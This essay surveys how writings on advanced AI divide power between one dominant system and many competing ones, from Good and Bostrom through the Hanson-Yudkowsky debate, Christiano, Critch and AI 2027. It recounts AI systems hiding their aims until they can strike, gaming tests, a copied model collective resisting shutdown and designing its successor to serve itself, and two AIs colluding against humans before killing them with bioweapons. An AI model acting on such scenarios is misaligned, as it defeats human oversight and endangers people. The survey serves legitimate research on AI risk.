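# Attention to multipolar and single-actor scenarios of advanced AI

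## What counts as a single-actor or a multipolar scenario, and what counts as attention

Scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how many actors hold power. In a single-actor, or unipolar, scenario, one AI system, or one group that controls AI, gains lasting dominance. In a multipolar scenario, several AI systems, companies or states hold power and none dominates. Both kinds appear in academic papers, forecasts, policy documents, news stories and fiction. Some researchers think multipolar scenarios receive too little attention. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about papers, money and opinions, and partly on how "single-actor", "multipolar" and "attention" are defined.

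The two kinds of scenario call for different preparations. If one system will end up in control, nearly everything depends on that system's goals, and its developers have one chance to get them right. In a world of many systems, developers can learn from the faults of early ones, but competition may gradually make all of them behave worse. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) makes this comparison. Research that makes a single system safe may not reduce the dangers of competition.

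### The basic terms

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as a large language model together with software that runs it in a loop. The model produces a plan, the software carries out an action with the available tools, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. A coding assistant that edits a file, runs the tests, takes in the error messages and edits again is therefore an agent, but a chatbot that answers once is not. The report counts every running copy of a model as a separate agent, because each copy works from its own context. A swarm is a large group of agents acting in parallel, often copies of one model.

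Superintelligence is defined by ability alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1998 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). Critch and Krueger avoid building on the term because a system could endanger humanity with much less ability, for instance by copying itself faster than people could respond.

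A singleton, by contrast, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level (Bostrom, 2005, *What is a Singleton?*). That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would all qualify. A singleton may contain many different agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. Bostrom even includes a world in which all advanced cultures hold the same values, because the shared values would make them one agency in his broad sense. Single-actor scenarios are a narrower category, since a world republic that states formed by treaty would be a singleton even if no single AI system or group dominated it.

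A multipolar scenario is usually defined as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, gives this definition and credits Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Taken literally, it covers the present day. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), adds the conditions that the AI systems have different goals, each has only part of the power, none can destroy or control the others, and the situation lasts for a significant time. Neither definition guarantees humans any power. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) includes a multipolar catastrophe in which many AI systems of similar ability compete and cooperate among themselves while humans have lost all power.

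A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition, which requires the holder to have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. The holder might also decline to use the advantage, and a singleton could arise without one, through agreement.

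Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability. A takeoff is fast if it is too short for others to catch up, so its speed has to be measured against the gap between the leader and the runner-up. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the time a self-improving system takes to double its capability must be much shorter than its lead over the nearest competitor. If the leader is three months ahead and both sides double at the same steady rate, the leader has 2³ = 8 times its rival's capability when doubling takes a month, but only 2^(1/4), or about 1.2 times, when it takes a year.

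A lead also takes time to use. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, model two AI systems whose takeoffs last equally long, a time T, with the second starting later by a lag L. After takeoff the first system needs time A to plan and execute an attack that would permanently disempower its rival, and the second needs time D to complete a defence. The attack comes at T + A and the defence is ready at L + T + D, so the outcome is unipolar when

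A < L + D.

If an attack takes 30 days and a defence 10, a lag of 15 days leaves two powers and a lag of 60 days leaves one. The length of the takeoff doesn't enter the condition, but only because the model gives both systems the same takeoff time and measures everything in days, whatever the gap in ability. Takeoff speed can still matter through the attack and defence times, A and D, since a system that leaves takeoff with more ability needs less time for either task. In the model, a fast takeoff leads to a single-actor outcome only under further assumptions about attack and defence, though writers often treat the two as going together.

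### What "multipolar" can count

Writers who call a scenario multipolar may be counting AI systems, the companies or states that control them, or independent sets of goals, and these counts often differ. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses "multipolarity" for power and risk spread across many actors with different incentives and levels of skill. Wu requires different goals.

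| Case | AI systems running | Controllers | Independent sets of goals | Kind of scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs a thousand copies of one model | 1,000 | 1 | 1, if every copy works for the company's ends | Single-actor, if the company comes to dominate |
| Two rival national projects each run their own AI | 2, or many thousands if each project runs copies | 2 | 2, if each AI serves its own state | Multipolar, unless one project wins |
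| Many firms build agents that trade with one another | Millions | Many firms and their customers | Many | Multipolar, as long as no firm or group of agents dominates |

The company with a thousand copies causes the most confusion. A study of how the copies interact would be a study of many agents, but there is only one centre of power. Even so, copies that share a design may still have different goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identical preferences from merely symmetric ones. Two players who each want the same prize for themselves have symmetric preferences, which make them opponents. A thousand copies that each seek the most profit for a different customer would be in the same position.

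Counting the systems is also difficult. Critch and Krueger treat computing units as separate systems when each is tightly connected inside and only loosely connected to the rest, but they accept that for some purposes the whole collection is better seen as one system. Their labels give the number of human stakeholders first and the number of AI systems second, so the company with its copies is "single/multi" and the economy of many firms is "multi/multi". If several governments shared control of one AI, that would be "multi/single". They leave open the question of when to count an institution as one stakeholder, which is hard to answer for a national project whose ministries, army and contractors disagree.

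Polarity here means the number of independent centres of power. While people control their AI systems, the centres are companies and states. If AI systems have escaped control, the count depends on their goals and their ability to act on those goals. A thousand escaped copies count as one centre if they pursue one end together, but not if they fight each other. Multipolar scenarios still vary widely. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* separates an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing systems from a "fully diluted" world with an enormous number of them. Game theory can treat a few systems as individual players, whereas a large population calls for the methods of economics and evolutionary biology.

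### Multi-agent safety is a different category

Multi-agent safety is research on harms that arise from interactions between AI systems. Hammond and colleagues exclude from their survey any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one system. They sort the remaining failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as in a market. Cooperative AI, a neighbouring field, looks for ways to help AI systems and the people who use them cooperate where that is beneficial.

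Much of this work does not depend on assumptions about who holds power in the world. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to arise most often where a single principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) deploys several agents on one task. In one of their examples, one driving model is trained to make way for an ambulance by moving right, as in the United States, and another by moving left, as in India. Both are trained for the same purpose, but together they can still block the road.

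Reid and colleagues divide the field into three tiers by who governs the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules for a shared platform. In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties and no central authority governs them. A paper about the insurer's system belongs to multi-agent safety but is not about a multipolar future. Research on open environments comes much closer because it involves many controllers and conflicting goals, but it too can be about ordinary commerce under ordinary governments.

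Conversely, a study of how two states might race to build superintelligence, and go to war over it, describes a multipolar scenario even if the two AI systems never exchange a message. Measuring interest in multipolar scenarios by the volume of multi-agent research will therefore include some irrelevant papers and miss some relevant ones.

### Attention share and neglect

An attention share is the fraction of a stated body of papers, articles, money or answers that concerns a given kind of scenario. The body has to be stated because the share depends on it. Suppose that in some year 30 papers describe multipolar scenarios and 70 describe single-actor ones. The 30 multipolar papers are 30% of the papers that describe either kind, 3% of the AI safety literature if it contains 1,000 papers, and 0.03% of the literature on AI as a whole if it contains 100,000. All three figures are correct, so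 a writer could make multipolar scenarios look neglected or well covered by choosing among them.

The other 900 safety papers in the example are also hard to classify. Many of them might study one model at a time, testing whether it answers honestly or follows instructions. Studying a single system does not imply a belief that a single system will dominate. Counting all 900 as "single-actor" gives a ratio of 97 to 3, while excluding them gives 70 to 30. Excluding them is sounder when the question is about scenarios, but they have to be included when the question is which problems researchers are working on.

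A keyword search still requires decisions about what counts. A search for "polarity" would find *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), which uses the term for whether a harm comes from one agent or from interactions among several, not for who holds power. A search for "multipolar" could miss accounts that use the terms "AI polytheism", "multi-AI competition" or "multi/multi delegation", and would find articles on international politics that use the word for relations among states.

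Neglect means that a scenario's share of attention is below a stated standard. Hammond and colleagues claim neglect when they call multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They say this is because advanced multi-agent systems were still rare at the time and because researchers had not yet solved even the simpler problem of making one system safe. The second reason could also justify the low share, if the simpler problem really has to be solved first.

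Whether a share of attention is large enough depends on the standard used to judge it, as two views discussed by Critch and Krueger show. On the optimistic view, which they describe but do not adopt, people who have learned to control single powerful systems will manage the interactions among them by political means, as governments did when they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Little technical research on multiple systems would then be needed in advance. On the pessimistic view, the better precedent is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing automated trading programs helped cause sudden disorder in the American stock market. Critch and Krueger favour preparing in either case. An optimist might consider a 3% share ample and a pessimist might consider it far too small, even if they agree on the count. Other standards start from how likely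 a scenario is, how much harm it would do, or how much one more researcher could achieve. Under any of these standards, the size of a share is not enough to show whether it is adequate.

### The kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence measure different aspects of attention. Close reading of books, essays and scenario documents can show how an author divides power and which assumptions lead to that division, though a famous text may not be typical of its time. Finding out what is typical requires counts of research papers and policy documents. These counts give shares like those described above, and are subject to every difficulty of classification.

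Expert surveys record which outcomes researchers think are likely and which problems they want more work on. Researchers may rate a scenario as likely without working on it, so a useful check is to look at grant records, which show where funders sent money, or at least promised to send it. These records are hard to interpret because one grant can support work that applies to both kinds of scenario, and a funder's label may not match the research.

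Studies of news coverage measure how many articles appear and how journalists frame the subject, but not what readers took from the articles. Public surveys come closer to measuring that, but the pollster picks the questions, and a person who calls a risk serious when asked may never have thought of it before. Experiments that give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of AI and compare their answers can show that a description changes people's views. Studies of news coverage are better suited to measuring how often people meet such descriptions outside the experiment.

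## How the founding texts framed advanced AI, 1965 to 2021

### Good's first machine

In 1965, Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the argument behind most single-actor scenarios. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

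Good's title and famous paragraph concern one machine, but the argument compares machines only with people. Every step would still hold if ten laboratories built ultraintelligent machines in the same month. The argument leads to a single dominant system only if the first machine improves so quickly that the second comes too late to matter, and Good's paragraph does not include that premise. Good (1962) had already described several "main machines" that would house the brains of simpler robots and give political and economic advice, some of it on problems the machines themselves had caused, such as unemployment.

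James Barrat wrote in a piece for Gizmodo that discussions of the subject rarely leave out Good's paragraph. In his book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Barrat also reported a 1998 note in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening line should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. The paragraph doesn't mention such competition.

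### Bostrom's case for a single top-level power

AI plays only a small part in Nick Bostrom's 2006 note on the singleton. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, mainly because he extrapolated from the way human societies have combined into ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international organisations. He also thought a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could give one agency a lead, which it could use to stop others catching up. States might also create a singleton by agreement after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of the world wars. Better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to form, while better cryptography might make some kinds harder to form.

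Bostrom's reasons for wanting a singleton are an early list of multipolar dangers. Many independent powers might be unable to stop an arms race, or to prevent one state from seizing a decisive technological advantage and using it against everyone else. Evolutionary competition might push them towards a future that nobody wanted. They might also race to colonise space and burn up its resources on the way, an outcome the economist Robin Hanson had modelled in 1998. Bostrom used Hanson's paper as his example of a world without a singleton in a November 1998 mailing-list message, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*.

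Bostrom also gave reasons to fear a singleton. If one state among many ruins its economy, rivals can overtake it, its people can leave, and more successful neighbours can serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and good enough surveillance might make it permanent. Bostrom expected power to become concentrated in the end, but most of his argument would hold even if nobody ever built a superintelligent machine, so the note is a poor example of a text that assumes one AI will take over.

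### The crux between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the premise missing from Good's paragraph in a long exchange of blog posts. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that one AI might improve itself so fast that it could take over the world before anyone caught up. He called this "foom". Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, thought that improvements would spread through the economy and that many parties would grow together. The institute published the posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

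Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that each help to improve the others. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart understood the most important invention of his century earlier than almost anyone and ran a skilled team on this plan for years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He saw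 no reason why a small team with a self-improving AI should do better.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's usual comparisons, farming and industry, were too small. He preferred the first molecule that copied itself. Nothing else on Earth was copying itself, so it had no partners to trade improvements with, and everything alive descends from it. He treated the human brain as a second such case. In Hanson's account, by contrast, farming spread about half through conquest by the first farmers and half through copying and intermarriage by their neighbours, and the regions that industrialised first still needed to trade with others, who could copy them.

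The two men agreed about more than these comparisons suggest. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest, including unequal resources, leaks of information, shared standards, and how much depends on a few crucial design choices. Yudkowsky accepted them all. He added several of his own, of which the most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. The disagreement that remained can be set out in four steps:

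1. *An AI project produces a system that helps to improve AI.* Both men accepted that this could happen.
2. *Can other projects use the improvement?* Yudkowsky thought they mostly could not. Two AIs of different design that each learn what an apple is have in effect written the idea in different languages, and the researchers he knew rewrote their own code and started learning from scratch. Hanson answered that visionaries always build incompatible systems, whereas commercial developers settle on standards because those who share improve faster.
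3. *Does intelligence come from a few deep insights or from a great mass of content?* Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, meaning the basic design that lets a mind learn. Hanson thought that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, which no small team could produce alone.
4. *Does each improvement make the next one easier?* Yudkowsky pointed to the visible flaws in human thinking as a sign that progress need not slow down near the human level. Hanson said that one can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. In economies, he argued, dozens of factors speed one another up, yet the total usually comes to steady exponential growth.

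A simple calculation, which neither of them used, shows why the second step matters so much. Suppose that 100 equal projects each make one improvement a month, and that each can use a tenth of what the others produce. A project that shares with the others gains 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.9 improvements a month. A project that works alone gains 1, so it would have to be about eleven times as inventive to keep up. Secrecy helps very little, because a project that takes from the others and gives nothing back gains 10.9 a month while each rival gains 10.8. But if nothing transfers, every project gains 1, and the first one whose improvements raise its own rate of improvement leaves the others behind. A strong enough feedback loop inside one project could also outweigh the benefits of sharing, so the fourth step still matters even if Hanson is right about the second.

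Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. They also disagreed about what foom required. Hanson described an AI growing by more than twenty orders of magnitude within about a week. Yudkowsky said the growth would be spread over several stages and that even a two-year foom would be enough for his argument. Hanson answered that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unprecedented.

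At a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky summed up his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson compared it to a film villain inventing a whole arsenal on a private island. He accepted that it had some chance of happening and said somebody ought to be working on it, but he objected to treating it as the most likely outcome. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the main issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

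Yudkowsky pictured a small team with a few brilliant ideas, and Hanson expected software copies of human brains to arrive before hand-coded AI. Neither foresaw the industry that developed later. Large language models partly support both views on the third step, since they rely on both a few general methods and enormous quantities of human writing.

Thousands of blog readers followed the debate in 2008, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. When the book came out, an economist blogging at Econlib agreed with Hanson that change would be gradual and decentralised, but doubted that superintelligence was plausible at all. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson later said that examples of large, "lumpy" innovations that had greatly improved a system could change his mind, particularly signs of important differences in architecture between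 human and other primate brains.

### What *Superintelligence* contained, and what readers kept

Bostrom took up the same question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which reached a far wider public than the blog posts. He defined the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as "optimisation power", the effort and skill applied to improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. Once the system itself supplies most of the optimisation power, growth can accelerate sharply unless recalcitrance also rises.

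Bostrom then compared the length of the takeoff with the leader's head start, which in past technology races was typically between a few months and a few years. A takeoff lasting hours or days would therefore probably produce a single winner, while one lasting decades probably would not. A takeoff lasting months or years could produce either outcome. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely, so he leaned towards a single winner, but that conclusion depends on his stated assumption about speed.

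One of the book's fifteen chapters is about multipolar scenarios. It describes an economy in which people can copy digital workers as cheaply as software. Employers make copies until a worker's wage falls to the cost of running another copy, which may be far below what a human needs to live. Bostrom compared human workers with horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. People who own capital could still become very rich, at least while their property rights last. The digital workers might lead short lives of constant labour, and competition might eventually remove consciousness if minds work more efficiently without it. He called the result a Disneyland without children, a society full of technological marvels with nobody to benefit from them.

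The chapter also explains how such a world could still end in a singleton. A second technological leap might give one power the decisive advantage that nobody gained from the first. Groups of copied minds with identical goals could grow into very large organisations, because they would not have the internal conflicts that limit human ones. The remaining powers could also unite by treaty. Bostrom therefore treated multipolarity as possibly temporary, which is one reason a reader could finish the book thinking mainly about a single AI.

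The book's most vivid story is about a single machine that gets better at improving itself, hides its aims while it is weak, prepares in secret, and strikes once it can no longer lose. A 2020 survey of AI safety researchers named a scenario of this kind after the book. Its organisers later said this was probably a mistake, because the book contains many scenarios and they had used the one they thought most people remember. That was their impression of other readers, which they had not measured. The book does cover other scenarios, and gives a whole chapter to an economy of competing minds.

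### Economies of many minds and services

Soon after the book appeared, the research group AI Impacts tried to start a research programme on its multipolar scenarios. *Event* (Grace, 2015) announced a workshop with Hanson on futures containing "a large number of similarly influential agents" instead of one winner. The workshop took place on 26 January 2015 in a private house in Berkeley and was to last two to three hours.

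The workshop produced AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which has 31 entries on how multipolar worlds might arise, what would happen in them, and how to make them safe. Several follow directly from the debate of 2008, such as collecting records of how lumpy past AI progress has been, and finding out how far ahead leading software teams usually are and how often the lead changes. Others concern life in a multipolar world, such as whether people could keep their investments while faster minds experienced the equivalent of ages, or whether one vote per person could survive if anyone with money could create voters. The list also proposes testing the common view that a multipolar outcome would be better in the long run than domination by one unfriendly AI.

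Grace (2015) wrote two weeks later, in *Multipolar research questions*, that the workshop had gone well. She recommended the list to people applying for a new round of grants from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks. It is unknown how many applicants used the list.

One item on the list was to choose one multipolar scenario and predict it in detail, which Hanson was already doing. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it as software, an emulation he calls an "em". Ems can do any job that the original person could, and a firm can copy a good one as often as it likes. Competition pushes wages down to about the cost of the hardware, and the economy doubles every month or so. Most ems descend from perhaps a few hundred of the most productive humans, and copies of the same person form clans that organise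 much of business and politics. Ordinary humans live in retirement on whatever they own. No em or firm takes over the world in the book, although a clan with millions of members might act as one centre of power.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson repeated his case against a local intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprinted the passage and called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, found the book thoughtful but did not agree with all its claims. It gave Hanson $277,435 over three years to analyse a different multipolar scenario, in which human-level AI results from the steady accumulation of ordinary software and no one actor dominates. The funder said that this was not necessarily the most likely path and that its main worry was learning later that it could have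 foreseen the scenario was very unlikely.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI had to consist of minds. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from how developers already work. They build systems for particular tasks, such as translating text or designing a part, and increasingly automate the steps of that work, including writing code, choosing training data and testing results. As they automate more steps, AI development speeds up. The whole research process, with its many tools and people, then improves recursively without any single program having to rewrite itself. Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services", which would provide any service people wanted, including the development of new services, at a superintelligent level.

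Good's argument relied on a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which Drexler replaced with a collection of systems that does so jointly. He accepted that people could still build a single powerful agent with long-term goals, but it would be much harder for such an agent to take over a world that already had equally capable services, some of them devoted to security. Drexler's report deals more with the structure of AI than with who owns it, so the world it describes could be either single-actor or multipolar.

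AI safety researchers, including Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, discussed the report on the Alignment Forum within weeks, and Shah summarised it. Gwern Branwen had already published a serious objection in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that only answer requests, because waiting for a human is slow and agents can also choose better how to learn. If that is right, Drexler's services would be a stage on the way to agents.

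### Failures without a single culprit

In March 2019, Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published a short post titled *What failure looks like*. The post opens with the "stereotyped image" of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Christiano (2019) thought events would probably not go that way and described two other mechanisms.

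In the first, society gets what it can measure. Trial and error works well for goals with quick, measurable results, such as persuading voters or reducing reported crime, but badly for helping voters understand their choice or preventing crime whether or not it is reported. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through many more strategies. Companies then raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces improve their figures by suppressing complaints. People correct the worst cases for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning, the corrections come to depend on automated trial and error too, and people gradually lose their influence over society's direction. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

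The second mechanism is more abrupt. Training tries out an enormous number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence for its own sake will score well because performing well gains it influence. Tests for good behaviour may only teach it to pass tests. Many such systems could work usefully for years. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes some of them to fail, the failures spread, and the others stop cooperating because they now gain more from positioning themselves for the aftermath.

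Christiano assumed broad deployment across an economy, which makes his scenario multipolar in form, but he did not think the number of actors was essential. The second mechanism could operate inside one computer or in an economy of interacting agents. He wrote that a fast enough takeoff would move his expectations back towards the stereotype, with the same problems occurring inside one laboratory. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees" and so creating a collective system much more powerful than themselves, which could prevent them from reversing course.

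LessWrong's editors promoted the site's copy of this post, which reached 437 points and 55 comments. At least two later posts mainly clarify it or summarise the discussion, and the curriculum of an introductory course on AI safety links to it. The 2020 survey used both of the post's mechanisms as scenarios.

Two years after Christiano, Andrew Critch (2021) focused on competition itself. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories in which humanity dies out although no person or machine is chiefly to blame. In the main one, companies adopt software that can do a manager's work. Those that automate faster make deals faster, and the rest must follow or shrink. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, forming what Critch called a "production web", and they stop needing human workers, banks or suppliers.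 People receive cheap goods and generous severance payments, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people understand that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for food and housing and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up arable land, drinking water or oxygen that people need and machines do not.

Critch then retold the story with variations. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same because competition rewards any company that removes the next human delay. He called such a pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues when someone interferes with one part, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who performs each step. He compared it to a group walking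 to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the group keeps going and that person catches up, and different people can lead at different moments.

In a second, much shorter kind of story, two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons and promise total retaliation for any attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Keeping a human in the loop does not help if the system gives that person false information. A more reliable system would lower the risk, but Critch also counted the policy of answering threats with threats as a cause of the war.

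The stories matter for research priorities because they suggest a different remedy. If the cause is a badly designed AI, the natural response is to give each system better goals. If it is competitive pressure, people also need to reduce that pressure or change the rules under which companies and states interact. Critch considered both necessary. One reply to the post identified a gap in the production web's logic. A fully automated company whose AI served its shareholders well could trade in the same network, be about as efficient, and use its wealth for them. Competition explains why every company automates, but the bad outcome also requires the companies' goals to go wrong. In the story, they go wrong because the goals are large, opaque networks of numbers that training has tuned for productivity. The alignment of individual systems therefore remains part of the explanation, even though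 the scenario was meant to draw attention away from it.

Critch explicitly complained that people in the humanities and social sciences were finding most of these processes, while few researchers thought technically about both extinction and groups of agents. His post received 271 points and 64 comments, according to his author page on a mirror of LessWrong, and Oregon State University's AI alignment reading group spent a session on it.

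### Dating the ideas and counting their followers

Multipolar scenarios appeared in the early literature, and the ideas may be older than the texts that record them. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) traces the expectation that machines will take control to a 1951 lecture by Turing, which already refers to "machines" in the plural. By 1998 Hanson had modeled many competitors wasting the resources of space. His 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, described an economy with billions of machine workers to engineers outside the small circle that read the blog debate. Critch credited several predecessors, including the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who in 2016 had written about an "ascended economy" of companies that trade without humans.

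Until about 2016, Hanson contributed to nearly every detailed multipolar account described here: the space race in Bostrom's note, the debate, the workshop and the book on ems. Readers who found Hanson's economics unconvincing had few alternatives. From 2019 the authors were more varied, and their scenarios relied less on brain emulation and more on machine learning as companies already practised it.

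The documented receptions are weak evidence of how many people held any of these views. The 437 points for Christiano's post and 271 for Critch's came from members of one website, who may vote for good writing or an interesting mistake without agreeing with the post. Christiano's post had also been collecting votes for two years longer. Open Philanthropy funded work on a scenario that it did not think was necessarily the most likely, so even a grant does not necessarily show that the funder expected the scenario. A paragraph can also become famous without its readers accepting the conclusion that others draw from it. Thousands of people followed Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008, but the published posts do not show how many ended up agreeing with either.

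## How scenario documents of 2025 and 2026 divide power among AI systems

The founding texts mostly argued about advanced AI in general terms. By 2025 several groups had a large industry to extrapolate from, and they wrote narratives with specific dates, fictional companies, stolen models and committee votes. Such a narrative has to specify how many companies are near the lead, whether copies of an AI work together, and who can switch it off, so readers can compare the documents on these points.

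### What to record about each scenario

Five codes are enough for a comparison:

- **AI systems that matter.** A system counts if its choices change the outcome. Copies of one model count as one system while they work for a shared end.
- **Controlling actors.** These are the companies, governments or committees that can stop or redirect one of those systems.
- **Speed.** Where a document gives dates, this is the time from AI that automates the coding in AI research to AI far better than people at everything.
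- **What goes wrong.** This is the main harm in the story, if there is one.
- **Blame.** This is whatever would have had to be different, on the author's own account, to prevent the harm.

The first two counts often change during a story, so a single figure for either can be misleading. Assigning blame takes the most judgement. If a company cuts corners because a rival is close behind, one coder may blame the company while another blames the race between them.

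### *AI 2027*, passage by passage

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known of these stories. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They set the story in 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year for human-level AI, although their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

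AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. China gathers its AI researchers around one company, DeepCent, and its spies steal OpenBrain's model Agent-2. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has goals that its makers did not intend. When staff find evidence of these goals, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the model. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

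The table below codes the story up to that vote and then through the race ending. The last column counts a set of goals only if its holder is a capable AI or can still control one.

| When | AI systems | Who controls them | Independent sets of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to 2026 | OpenBrain's models, with rivals' 3–9 months behind | OpenBrain, several American rivals, DeepCent | Several, all human |
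| February 2027 | Agent-2, now in American and Chinese hands | Two leading sides | 2, both human |
| March to June 2027 | 200,000 or more copies of Agent-3; DeepCent runs Agent-2 | The same two sides | 2, both human |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4; DeepCent two months behind | The same two sides, with OpenBrain's grip weakening | 3: the American side, China, Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | 400,000 copies of Agent-5 | The same two sides, one of them largely in name | 3, since Agent-5 serves Agent-4 |
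| Early 2028 | Agent-5 and China's DeepCent-2 | Two governments, in name | 2, both belonging to AIs |
| 2029 | Consensus-1, which replaces both | Nobody | 1, a compromise between the two |

Counting OpenBrain and the White House separately would add one to the early rows, since officials in the story worry that the company's aims differ from the country's. The number of independent sets of goals would still fall to one as the number of copies rises to 400,000.

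The copies count as one system because the AI Futures Project's online text treats them as one. OpenBrain's staff come to use the name "Agent-4" for the whole collective. A single copy does not mind being shut down, because that happens all the time in ordinary research, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 around one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, so the hundreds of thousands of new copies do not add an independent aim.

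DeepCent-2 is a separate party whose goals differ somewhat from Agent-5's, and the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries hand over more of their forces to AI. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 officially serves America and China but actually serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that the Chinese AI's goals have a place in the resulting world, but that they left out the details because "it didn't seem important".

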